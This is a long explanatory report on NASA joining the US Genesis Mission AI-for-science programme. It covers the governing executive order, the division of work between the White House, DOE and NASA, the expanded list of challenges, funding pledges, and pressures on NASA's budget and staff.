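# NASA's role in the Genesis Mission, the US government's AI-for-science programme

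## What NASA announced in July 2026

On 22 July 2026 NASA, the US space agency, announced that it was supporting the Genesis Mission, a government programme to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump had created the programme by executive order the previous November. The Department of Energy (DOE) is building its shared computing platform, and by the summer other agencies were joining with problems they wanted to solve. NASA's two problems were how to make new discoveries from data its missions have already collected and how to develop space systems faster. The programme is unrelated to NASA's earlier Genesis spacecraft, which left Earth in August 2001, collected solar wind (particles streaming from the Sun) for 28 months and returned in September 2004, according to NASA's catalogue of the samples.

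NASA made the announcement on the day of the Genesis Mission Summit, which DOE sponsored at the Capital Hilton in Washington. The registration page described an invitation-only meeting of roughly 300 to 600 researchers, agency heads, members of Congress and industry partners (Department of Energy, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Summit Agenda* (2026) lists Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), and Energy Secretary Chris Wright as the opening speakers, followed by Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who runs the programme day to day. A panel of agency leaders was scheduled for 10:00, and NASA published its press release, Taveau's *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery* (2026), at 10:04.

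NASA's release was one of several that morning. In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), Kratsios gave the total that federal agencies had pledged. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) named the department's first research teams, nearly 300 of them. The programme's official list of problems, the National Science and Technology Challenges, grew from 26 to 33, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The statement from NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman is identical in the NASA and White House releases, so the two offices evidently prepared their texts together.

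### The two priorities

NASA describes its new challenges under two headings, one of which is "strengthening America's superiority in space". The agency says space is becoming more crowded each year and that it must develop advanced systems faster than traditional engineering methods allow. Those systems also have to work together across spacecraft, communications, logistics and operations on the surface of other worlds, which makes each of them harder to design alone.

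The other heading is a new era of innovation built on the agency's past science and engineering. In practice this means NASA's archives, which hold more than 150 petabytes of data (a petabyte is one million gigabytes). NASA says their size and complexity make it difficult to examine every observation by traditional methods. It hopes AI can help scientists connect data from different missions, instruments and simulations, spot patterns people have missed, improve predictions, and find new results in data researchers have already studied.

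Isaacman's case for joining is that Americans have paid for the data, the missions and the expertise over generations, and the Genesis Mission is a chance to turn them into "faster science, stronger engineering, and better mission outcomes". This argument is stronger for the archives than for the engineering. The telescopes and orbiters have already flown, so a discovery in their old data requires only analysis. A new spacecraft still has to be designed, built and tested, and past spending helps only if an AI model can learn something useful about the next project from the records of earlier ones.

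NASA expects computing power and AI capability from DOE. NASA mentions DOE once in the body of the release, where it says that DOE's computing and NASA's mission expertise together could "shorten the path from concept to operational readiness". NASA does not specify a supercomputer, a laboratory or an amount of computing time.

### How firm the commitment is

NASA describes its role cautiously in the release. It "is exploring how its missions, data, and expertise can support" the challenges and help develop the AI tools. It "will explore" how AI can unlock discoveries in the archives, and it says those tools "could help" scientists. The only step NASA reports having taken is introducing its challenges. Isaacman does use the word "committed", but about applying NASA's research and development to "other initiatives within government", a broader and vaguer promise than contributing to this programme.

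NASA gave no budget, staff numbers, list of projects or deadline, while officials from the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation gave dollar figures for their parts that day. The White House also went further than NASA did, stating in its release that NASA and DOE "will apply physics-informed and agentic AI" to the 150 petabytes. This is the only NASA challenge among the 18 the White House chose to describe, and the space superiority challenge is not among them.

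At the summit, Isaacman said that getting past "the limitations of chemical propulsion" would be part of NASA's Genesis strategy, FedScoop reported. The written release does not mention propulsion.

Almost nothing in the July text is specific enough for an outsider to check, a year later, whether NASA had kept its word. This doesn't show that NASA lacked a plan, since agencies often announce that they are joining something before they settle who will do what.

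### The programme NASA joined

Trump signed Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), on 24 November 2025. The order establishes a national effort to apply AI to scientific discovery and compares it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. According to the order, the federal government holds the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. The order calls for training AI models on these datasets and building AI systems that test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

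For the Genesis Mission, Trump told the Secretary of Energy to set up the American Science and Security Platform, which is to bring together supercomputers, datasets, AI models and laboratory equipment. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI* (2025) describes it as a "closed-loop AI experimentation platform". In a closed loop, an AI system proposes an experiment, automated instruments carry it out, and the results shape the next proposal. Trump gave general leadership of the mission to his science adviser, though DOE and much of the press call the programme DOE-led.

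The Secretary also had 60 days to propose at least 20 challenges of national importance. Trump listed six fields that these had to cover:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

Space is not among them. NASA's route in was through two other provisions, one allowing participating agencies to propose additional challenges and the other requiring the Secretary to review the list every year. Participating agencies "shall use the Platform" for research on the listed challenges, but only as far as their missions, the law and available funds allow. This duty is firmer than anything in NASA's release, though it still leaves agencies considerable discretion.

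The aim that officials quote most often is to double the "productivity and impact" of US science and engineering in ten years. It comes from DOE's launch announcement, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (copy on the website of NETL, a DOE laboratory), and does not appear in the order issued the same day. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year.

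It is less clear what would double. In June 2026 Gil spoke of doubling the productivity and impact of a "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine" (Nextgov, *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, 2026). In July the White House wrote of doubling the country's R&D output. These are different targets, because a country can double its output by spending twice as much, without becoming more productive. Neither Gil nor the White House gave a unit of measurement or a starting year.

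The order does require the Secretary to report annually on results, including "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies", but a list of achievements does not measure productivity. The think tank IFP raised a similar concern in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, urging Congress to require clarity about the programme's concrete goals and then to support it. Gil called the programme "a decade-long endeavor" in an interview with Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. On that timescale, the first year could not show whether the doubling is on course.

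### Why the Department of Energy

The Genesis Mission is housed in the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs 17 national laboratories. These are large research centres that work on subjects ranging from particle physics to the electric grid. They have some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which scientists use for detailed physical simulations. DOE grew partly out of the Manhattan Project and is still responsible for the country's nuclear weapons through its National Nuclear Security Administration.

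They also produce data. *What is Super Intelligence?*, a general explainer from the Department of Energy (DOE), cites the department's experiments in nuclear and plasma physics, its X-ray and neutron studies of materials, and its work on genomes. It adds that the department has funded basic research in applied mathematics and computer science since the 1960s. So DOE already had the machines and long experience with large scientific datasets, while NASA has different data and knows how to build and fly spacecraft.

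### "Super Intelligence" in government documents

The title of that explainer may mislead readers. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order, Executive Order 14434, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites and reports. In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. But as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Trump's order defines the term as whatever the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence covers. DOE's explainer describes SI as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, which would include a fairly simple weather-forecasting model.

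The change makes documents about the same programme look more different than they are, but a reader can take "SI" in a Genesis document to mean AI. The title of DOE's project announcement of 22 July included "AI-Driven". By 8 October the title was *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026), although Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects listed there still had "AI" in their names. NASA's July release uses "AI" throughout, but the agency has since been changing its own pages, including one from May 2024 that is now titled *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024). Dinner reported in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (2026), using internal documents and recordings, that employees have raised concerns about the effort while senior officials push to speed it up.

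### The kinds of AI involved

It is more useful to distinguish between kinds of AI. The White House names two for NASA's archives, physics-informed AI and agentic AI, and the programme's documents mention several others that matter for spacecraft. The examples below are simplified illustrations, not NASA projects.

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many narrower tasks. For example, a team might train one on millions of satellite pictures by hiding parts of each picture and having the model fill in the gaps. To do this well, the model has to learn what rivers, fields and clouds generally look like. The team can then teach it to map floods using a few hundred pictures with flooded land marked, or to map fire damage using a few hundred with burnt forest marked. Labelled examples are expensive to produce, and adapting a foundation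 model takes far fewer of them than training a new model for each task.

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of steps. To find out whether a star dims at regular intervals, an agent might write a program to download the star's brightness record, run it, get an error because some dates are missing, correct the program, and then test for a repeating pattern. A conventional program would have stopped at the error. Because an agent chooses its own steps, it can also make a bad choice early and build on it, so someone has to be able to check the steps as well as the answer.

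Physics-informed AI has known physical laws in its training or its structure. Take a metal bar with three thermometers on it. Many different temperature curves pass through three points, and a model that only fits the readings may choose an impossible one. A physics-informed model also pays a penalty during training wherever its curve breaks the law of heat flow. In outline, training tries to make this sum as small as possible:

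total error = mismatch with the measurements + weight × violation of the physical law

The developer chooses the penalty's weight. The penalty pushes the model towards answers consistent with the law but does not guarantee them, because a small violation may allow a closer fit to the readings. Some designs build the law into the model's structure, so that the model cannot produce an answer that breaks it.

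A surrogate model is a fast AI approximation of a slow physics simulation. If one simulation of the airflow around a capsule entering the atmosphere takes a day, engineers might run it 500 times at different speeds and angles and train a model on the results. The model can then give an estimate for a new speed and angle in a fraction of a second, so the engineers can compare thousands of designs and then run the full simulation on the best few. Outside the range of those 500 runs, the estimate may be badly wrong but look just as precise.

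*The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (Department of Energy, 2026) gives an example of the speeds DOE is aiming for. The GridFM 2.0 project is meant to simulate up to a billion electric grid scenarios in 24 hours, or more than 11,000 a second.

A digital twin is a computer model of one physical system, kept up to date with measurements from it. A twin of a satellite's battery would start from the design and then take in the voltage and temperature readings that the satellite sends down. These readings update the model as the battery ages, so engineers can estimate when the battery will no longer power the satellite through its time in the Earth's shadow. An identical battery used harder on another satellite would need its own twin. Engineers may put a surrogate model inside a twin so that it can keep up with incoming data, but the twin still depends on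 the sensors installed before launch.

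## How the White House, DOE and NASA divide the work

The White House sets the overall direction of the Genesis Mission, and DOE runs it from day to day. NASA contributes data and problems to work on, but keeps control of its own staff, budget and missions. Executive Order 14363, which sets up this arrangement, is fairly precise about what DOE must do and much less so about agencies such as NASA.

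### What the executive order assigns

Michael Kratsios, the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, has general leadership of the mission. Under section 2(c) of the order, as published in the Federal Register, this role includes coordinating the agencies and issuing guidance. Kratsios also directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, but the order never mentions that office, so its authority over the mission comes from his position as Assistant to the President.

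Kratsios works through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a White House body of cabinet secretaries and agency heads that coordinates science policy across the government. Section 5(a) tells Kratsios to convene interested agencies through the council in order to:

- align their AI programmes, datasets and research with the mission, without duplicating each other's work
- identify data that could help
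- develop a process and a resourcing plan for bringing agency data and infrastructure into the mission
- launch joint funding calls or prize competitions
- coordinate research funding and access to experimental resources

The resourcing plan matters most for NASA, because someone has to decide how its archives will reach DOE's computers and who will pay for it. The plan covers only "appropriate and available agency data", and only as far as the law and available funds permit.

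Energy Secretary Chris Wright has more specific duties but narrower authority. Section 2(b) makes the Secretary "responsible for implementing the Mission within DOE", so Wright can set priorities for DOE and combine its resources but gains no power over NASA's. Besides the platform and the list of challenges, Wright is responsible for the standard agreements under which companies and universities take part (section 5(c)). Section 3(d) also requires the Secretary to plan how to bring in datasets from other agencies. This overlaps with the plan Kratsios has to develop, so NASA's data managers could have to deal with both offices about the same archives.

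Darío Gil's role comes from a clause that lets the Secretary put a senior political appointee in charge of daily operations. The programme's main web page, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), calls him "DOE's director for the Genesis Mission", a title within the limits of section 2(b).

Participating agencies have few duties beyond using the platform for research on the listed challenges. Under section 7, the order does not impair "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency". NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman therefore still decides what NASA contributes, within the budget and laws Congress has passed.

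DOE also handles the reporting. Under section 6, Wright must send the President an annual report through Kratsios and the White House budget director, with the first due by 24 November 2026. The report must cover progress in connecting DOE's laboratories with other federal research partners. NASA does not have to report separately, and the order does not require anyone to publish Wright's report, so the public may never see an official account of NASA's progress.

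This arrangement depends on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Gil said in June that Congress needs to pass a bipartisan law codifying the mission, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

### Who leads the mission

In its July release, NASA named OSTP as the mission's leader, and the White House called the mission "led by the White House". FedScoop called it "DOE-led" the same day. In November, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) still described it as "a Department of Energy-led effort".

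DOE's launch announcement, which NETL carries, described the mission as "a historic national effort led by the Department of Energy". A White House fact sheet from the same day presented it as a job for the Secretary of Energy. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission* (2026), a set of slides from May, names both DOE and OSTP as leaders of the programme.

Under the order, both Kratsios and DOE can be described as leading the Genesis Mission. Kratsios sets direction and coordinates agencies, while DOE does most of the work, since it operates the computers and wrote the first list of problems.

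The difference hardly mattered while DOE was almost the only participant. By July the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War), NASA and others had joined, and "DOE-led" would have implied that they answered to the Energy Secretary, who has no such authority under the order. This is probably why the White House changed its emphasis, although the only evidence is the timing.

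### From 26 challenges to 33

NASA was not part of the launch. The day after Trump signed the order, Cowing complained in *Launching the Genesis Mission Without NASA* (2025) that the White House fact sheet did not mention the agency, space, astronomy or aviation. Cowing, a former NASA biologist who edits the website NASA Watch, pointed out that NASA already used advanced computing and AI in all these areas.

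DOE published the first list on 12 February 2026 and announced it in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). The list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, contains 26 problems from DOE's own work, such as fusion, nuclear waste and the electric grid. The challenge closest to NASA's field was a physics one that would train AI on surveys of the cosmos and data from particle collisions.

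The order gave Wright 60 days to submit a list, and then gave Kratsios 30 days to review it and coordinate an expanded one with the other agencies. The expanded list was therefore due around 22 February at the latest. The multi-agency list appeared five months after that, on 22 July.

Agencies' duty to use the platform begins only once the expanded list exists, so on a plain reading the delay meant NASA had no such duty before July.

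Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer and an associate director of OSTP, told reporters at the summit that coordination with other agencies had been in development for "a number of months", FedScoop reported. Shortly before the summit, IFP had written that challenges that would use data from NASA and two other science agencies were under consideration.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, a 40-page document from July, sets out the 33 challenges. Comparing its titles and texts with February's gives this picture:

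| What happened to the challenges | Number on the July list |
|---|---|
| Kept from February with the same title | 17 |
| Reworked under a new or longer title | 5 |
| Formed, apparently, by merging four nuclear challenges | 1 |
| New | 10 |

The net increase of seven therefore understates the change. Of the ten new challenges, four concern health, two came from NASA, and the other four deal with living systems, biological threats, weapon components and insecure software. Whether all ten are new is debatable. "Predicting Living Systems", for example, might count as an offshoot of February's biotechnology challenge, and FedScoop described some of the additions as subsets of existing challenges.

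Official accounts of the list also differ slightly. The White House announced an Interior Department challenge, "Stewarding America's Natural Resources", which is not among DOE's 33. It covers minerals, water and underground energy, and overlaps with several of the DOE challenges.

### How many agencies take part

NASA and the White House counted "more than 15" agencies in July, as did GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). FedScoop counted 20. Both counts can be right, but readers may wonder which additional agencies FedScoop included.

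The counts most likely differ because some include parts of departments as separate bodies. The White House release names 12 departments and independent agencies: Agriculture, Commerce, Defense, Energy, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Interior, Transportation, Veterans Affairs, the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Science Foundation and NASA. It also names some of their component bodies. Counting the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) separately brings the total to 15, and a few more components would bring it to 20.

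"More than 15" is the safer figure for the number of members. FedScoop did not name the 20 it reported, and neither NASA nor the White House published a full list with its announcement. Membership was also changing. GovCIO reported that the research arm of Homeland Security joined in July, and described the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the latest to join.

### The four parts of a challenge

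Each challenge takes up about a page and has four labelled parts. NASA's archive challenge, "Mining Decades of Space Mission Data for Discovery", shows how they work:

- **Challenge** states the problem, here the size and complexity of the archives.
- **AI Solution** describes the tools and where they would help, with space weather, Earth observation and astrophysics as examples.
- **Justification** explains why these agencies should do the work and what each would supply.
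- **National Impact** describes the benefit, in this case a higher return on past spending in space.

The form has no space for a budget, schedule, named manager or measure of success. Some writers include numerical goals in their text anyway.

DOE used the same four parts in February, when the justifications explained why DOE was suited to each problem. For the joint challenges in July, the justifications listed contributions instead. The table shows NASA's two challenges alongside the Veterans Affairs (VA) challenge, in which DOE is also the main partner.

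| Challenge | What the partner agency supplies | What DOE supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Mining Decades of Space Mission Data for Discovery | NASA: more than 150 petabytes of science and aeronautics data, research problems, data management experience, expertise in building foundation models | Scientific data, supercomputing, specialised AI models, AI workflows, methods from existing DOE challenges |
| Ensuring American Space Superiority | NASA: science, technology and mission data, operational experience, engineering problems from the return to the Moon | The same list, with materials science as an example of the methods |
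| Delivering Better Health Outcomes for Veterans | VA: electronic health records and one of the world's largest collections of genomic data | A secure computing enclave at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, access to the Frontier supercomputer, expertise |

The list describes DOE's contribution to NASA's two challenges in almost the same words, even though searching old telescope data and testing a lunar habitat are very different jobs. The descriptions of the AI tools are also similar, and both resemble the wording of the manufacturing challenge from February. The text evidently follows a template, which is normal in government documents but suggests that the two agencies had not yet settled the specifics when the list came out.

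DOE put the space superiority challenge in the group "Protecting the Nation from Emerging Threats", with nuclear weapons and biological attacks, and placed the archive challenge with basic science. Yet the justification for the space superiority challenge covers only NASA and DOE. The Department of Defense is not a named contributor, even though it has its own satellites and a Space Force.

### How Veterans Affairs compares

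VA is much further along. According to the DOE document, VA and DOE have worked together since 2016 on secure computing with sensitive data. Copies of VA's clinical records and of the genomic data from its Million Veteran Program are already in the secure enclave at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, where researchers can analyse them on Frontier. The partnership has produced more than 50 scientific publications, and some of its findings, on suicide risk and prostate cancer, have reached clinical care. The researchers have also trained AI models on 1.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of clinical text.

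VA and DOE can therefore start their Genesis challenge with data in place and people who know how to use it. NASA's two texts do not mention a DOE laboratory, a supercomputer, a shared dataset or an earlier joint result.

Comparing NASA with VA is a little unfair to NASA. Medical records need a secure enclave because they are private, whereas most of NASA's science data are already public. NASA also has its own supercomputers and experience building foundation models. VA's text mentions no experience building such models. But public data still have to reach the machines that will process them, in a form AI models can use, and VA's case suggests that this kind of partnership can take years to mature.

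### Whether anyone can measure success

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, made the most detailed criticism of the challenges in early July 2026, when there were still 26. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, which IFP pointed out "had one goal, not 26". IFP argued that DOE should choose a few priorities and set measurable outcomes for them. For example, if the aim is cheaper electricity, DOE should state how much cheaper.

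This argument is partly political, because Congress was deciding whether to give DOE more money, and a few clear results would be easier to defend than a long list of hopes. It is also about management, because a programme with fewer priorities can give each one more attention and resources. IFP also noted that DOE's call for research proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges, which makes it harder to tell which list the programme should be held accountable for.

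IFP acknowledged that cutting the list, as it advised, would favour some DOE laboratories over others, because they work on different problems, and that members of Congress might oppose a programme that did nothing for their state. Within three weeks, DOE and the White House had lengthened the list instead.

The charge of vagueness is only partly fair. IFP itself praised the nuclear energy challenge, which aimed in February to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than 50%. The July document from the Department of Energy contains other targets:

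- The drug discovery challenge is meant to halve the time needed to bring a new drug to patients, now often more than a decade, within ten years.
- The electric grid challenge aims for decisions 20 to 100 times faster and an improvement of at least 10% in the cost and reliability of electricity.
- The nuclear emergency challenge aims to cut the time from detection to response "from days to hours".

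The grid target has no starting year for its 10%. The drug target equates halving the timeline with doubling the number of new treatments, which is true only if the number of drugs in development at any time stays the same and the failure rate does not rise. Still, someone could check in 2036 whether drug development had become twice as fast.

Neither of NASA's texts contains a numerical target. The only large number in them, 150 petabytes, is the amount of data NASA already has. The lack of a target is partly excusable for the archives, because nobody knows how many undiscovered planets or other objects the data contain, so a promised number of discoveries would mean little. NASA could still have set a goal for how much of the data scientists will search. In the archive text, NASA claims that "only a fraction has been truly examined" but does not estimate the fraction, so there is no baseline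 for such a goal.

The lack of a target is harder to excuse for space systems. Reactors, like spacecraft, are complicated machines that engineers must design, test and qualify with great care, yet DOE set a target for building reactors faster. NASA could have chosen one type of system, published how long its development takes now, and committed to shortening it. The only commitment in the text is to "compress the path from concept to trusted operational readiness".

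No official appears to have answered IFP directly. The closest thing to a reply came earlier, in March, when Gil gave three goals with target dates, none of which concerns space. In Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026), he listed quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s, and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade.

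On its web page about the challenges, which it revised in the autumn, DOE promises "measurable benefits" and also gives targets for individual projects. The Prometheus project, led by Idaho National Laboratory, aims to make reactor design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. A quantum sensor team at Brookhaven National Laboratory aims to cut calibration from hours to minutes.

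This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, because a challenge can stay broad if the projects under it have targets that outsiders can check. Outsiders cannot yet check NASA's two challenges this way, because DOE features neither on the page and NASA did not name any projects in its July release.

### Agreements between NASA and DOE

DOE and NASA have long cooperated formally, mostly on nuclear technology. DOE supplies the plutonium-fuelled generators that power NASA spacecraft such as the Perseverance rover on Mars. In October 2020 the agencies signed a memorandum of understanding on space exploration, including nuclear power and propulsion. In January 2026 they announced another, on developing a nuclear reactor for the surface of the Moon by 2030.

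These agreements give NASA and DOE experience working together on hardware, but they do not settle how to share archives, computing time or AI models. NASA cited no agreement with DOE in its July release on the Genesis Mission, and neither agency appears to have announced one for this work since.

NASA and DOE would probably need an agreement before doing much together. According to a DOE fact sheet, teams from across DOE offices and NNSA carry out the department's challenges under shared governance, common standards and a common schedule of milestones. NASA is outside that structure. The agreement would have to establish who manages a joint team, how much computing time NASA's researchers get, and whether NASA may run the resulting models on its own machines.

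## Who pays for NASA's part

At the summit, NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman estimated that the agency would contribute more than $100 million over the next few years, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics. The newsletter does not report which years or which part of NASA's budget he meant. The sum could cover new spending, staff time or work NASA was already doing. NASA's July press release contains no dollar figure.

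Spread over three years, $100 million is about $33 million a year, or roughly 0.14% of NASA's budget. That would pay for more than 40 research awards a year, each the size of DOE's smaller Genesis Mission awards.

### What is in the $5 billion

The White House did not break down the "more than $5 billion" by agency when it announced the total. The table lists the sums officials gave for individual agencies around the time of the summit, as reported by AIP and GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2026 had about ten weeks left at the time.

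| Agency | Amount | Period | Status of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | More than $200 million | Fiscal 2026 | From that year's budget |
| Department of Defense | More than $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 | Planned, subject to Congress |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $380 million for 20 automated laboratory sites, with the Astera Institute | Not given | Unclear how much is NSF's own |
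| NSF | Up to $100 million for preparing datasets for AI, plus over $80 million for data infrastructure | Not given | Unclear |
| DOE | More than $250 million for research awards | Awards of July 2026 | Mostly from DOE's regular budget |
| NASA | More than $100 million | Next few years | Isaacman's estimate |

These sums come to about $2.4 billion, or roughly half the total. FedScoop gave a slightly higher figure for the NSF laboratories, more than $400 million, but the share is still about half. Science Societies, an agricultural science group, also lists the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Agriculture as contributors, and some of the rest presumably comes from them.

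The total may not all be cash. The White House said agencies would contribute datasets and research facilities as well as awards and funding opportunities, but it did not explain how it valued these contributions. Contributing a dataset that an agency collected ten years ago, for example, is not new spending.

Little of the $5 billion is clearly new money. The largest known item is $1.3 billion that the Defense Department planned to spend in a year for which Congress had not passed a budget. On the day of the summit, Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the $5 billion would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If so, AI would get a larger share of federal research funding.

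NSF, for example, has made a large pledge, but the White House has asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by 55% in fiscal 2027, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. In *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, Liu (2026) reports that Asad Ramzanali, a former White House science official under President Biden, welcomed DOE's Genesis grants but worried that they came alongside the proposed NSF cut.

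NSF had also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). The quoted passage does not connect this money with Genesis. Still, a pledge to one programme doesn't mean that NSF is spending more on research overall.

### How DOE's competition works

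The clearest spending so far is DOE's own competition for research teams. DOE opened it on 17 March 2026 with $293.76 million from its current and earlier budgets. The rules are in the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), which describes two sizes of award:

- **Phase I** pays a small team $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months. The team has to build a research workflow that uses AI and measure whether the AI gives a real advantage.
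- **Phase II** pays a large team roughly $6 million to $15 million over three years to develop a promising approach.

DOE reviews each Phase I project after about six months and decides whether it may apply for Phase II. DOE expects only a small fraction of projects to win the larger Phase II award, and the others will end. A team that believes it has already reached the Phase I goals can apply directly for Phase II.

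Phase I teams need partners from at least two of three groups: DOE laboratories and facilities, companies, and universities or other non-profit bodies. Phase II teams must include both a DOE laboratory or facility and a company. Companies that receive funding must generally cover at least 20% of the cost of their part of the research.

The Department of Energy (DOE) selected 278 projects in July. Universities lead 168 of them, DOE laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). The largest is a $60 million nuclear energy project, four times the usual Phase II maximum. DOE still had to negotiate the awards and reserved the right to cancel any of them.

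In October the Department of Energy (DOE) added 12 Phase II projects, worth $159 million, and six Phase I projects. DOE gives a first-year total of 297 projects, one more than the sum of the 278 earlier projects and these 18. The two rounds together cost more than the $293.76 million in the call, probably because the larger awards run for three years, and DOE told applicants that money for later years would depend on Congress.

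### Whether any of the awards help NASA

DOE designed the competition before NASA had any challenges on the list. Applications were due in May, and NASA's challenges appeared two months later. Seventeen of the competition's 21 topics came from the February challenges, and the other four covered general needs of the programme.

DOE's rules allow other federal agencies to join teams but not to lead them, so NASA could not have led one. The same restriction covers federally funded research centres outside DOE, such as NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA scientists could take part as partners, even without DOE money, if they made a defined intellectual contribution.

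DOE has not publicly linked any of these awards to a NASA challenge. Its July announcement gives a total of 342 participating institutions but does not name them all. Fourteen are classed as "other", so a NASA centre could be among them.

AXESS, one of October's Phase II awards, is the project that comes closest to NASA's needs. A team led by Fermilab, a DOE particle physics laboratory near Chicago, will use AI to design microchips that can survive in space, in high radiation or in extreme cold. NASA could use such chips, but particle physicists also need electronics that tolerate radiation and cold, and DOE's description of the project does not mention NASA.

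The next competition is a better opportunity to add space, because the Department of Energy (DOE) plans to update the topics for a second round in fiscal 2027. A space topic would probably need money from NASA or a willing DOE office. DOE's official listing names six of its own offices behind the first call, each with its own field. When two other offices turned out to have no money in the competition, DOE removed them from the call and dropped one research area.

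### What companies have pledged

Companies have promised much more than NASA has. Their support goes through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which brings DOE's laboratories together with companies, universities and philanthropies. Pledges from its members passed $800 million in July (Department of Energy, 2026). The pledges, which include AI tools and compute credits, had reached $2.4 billion by 8 October (Wilkinson, 2026) and $2.5 billion by late November.

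Much of this support is in kind. Google promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to measure use of their models. IBM offered up to $50 million in access to quantum computers over five years. The value of such a pledge depends on the price a company sets for its own service, and credits can't pay the salary of an astronomer who checks a model's results, so $2.5 billion of this support is not equivalent to $2.5 billion in grants.

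When DOE announced its July awards, it promised the winners access to AI models and software from these partners but made no similar offer to NASA researchers. NASA also cannot spend the $1 billion from a separate partnership that DOE and Japan launched in June.

### NASA's own budget and staff

Congress gave NASA about $24.4 billion for fiscal 2026, including about $7.25 billion for science. In April, the White House asked for about $18.8 billion for fiscal 2027 and proposed cutting science by nearly half. Exploration, which includes the Moon and Mars programmes, would have grown by 9.4% to $8.51 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request*.

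NASA's two challenges draw on different parts of the agency. Most of the data in the archives came from science missions, while the work on space systems is closer to exploration and space technology. The White House proposed a deep cut to science, the part of NASA that knows most about the archives, three months before announcing a programme to find new discoveries in them.

Congress has not accepted the full cut to science. House appropriators backed a 17% cut, while Senate appropriators published a draft on 12 November that proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). The House cut would take about $1.2 billion from science in one year, around 12 times Isaacman's estimate for several years of Genesis work. The choice between the House and Senate figures matters far more to NASA's scientists than the Genesis pledge.

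The current stopgap funding runs out on 11 December, so lawmakers have until then to agree. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's funding and stop them from starting new activities. Under such a law, NASA would find it easier to describe its Genesis work as a continuation of existing projects than to launch something new.

NASA also has fewer staff than it used to. It said in July 2025 that nearly 4,000 employees, about a fifth of its civil service workforce, had applied to leave under the administration's voluntary resignation programmes. NASA has since been trying to bring more roles in-house, according to Axios' *10 minutes with NASA chief Jared Isaacman* (2026).

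Staff losses could hurt NASA's Genesis work even if its funding isn't cut. An AI model may flag a strange signal in an old recording, but someone who knows the instrument has to judge whether it is a discovery or a detector fault. Extra computing time won't replace that person if they have retired.

### The dispute over DOE's research money

DOE has also had to fund Genesis largely from its existing budget, and some scientists say this has taken money from other research. According to IFP, most of the funding comes from DOE's regular appropriations, either through its Office of Science or through money that the national laboratories set aside for research they choose. The main exception is the 2025 tax and spending law, which set aside $115 million for DOE's nuclear security agency and $150 million for the department's civilian work on AI in science.

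*Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first awards, in December 2025, came to $320 million and went largely to the national laboratories. According to Almeida (2026), nuclear physicists at the laboratories learned the following March that their programme budgets would fall by about a third. Almeida wrote that Congress had kept Office of Science funding fairly steady and that DOE was moving the money to Genesis. This account appeared on the blog of a company that sells grant-writing software, so it is weak evidence for the size of the cut or its cause.

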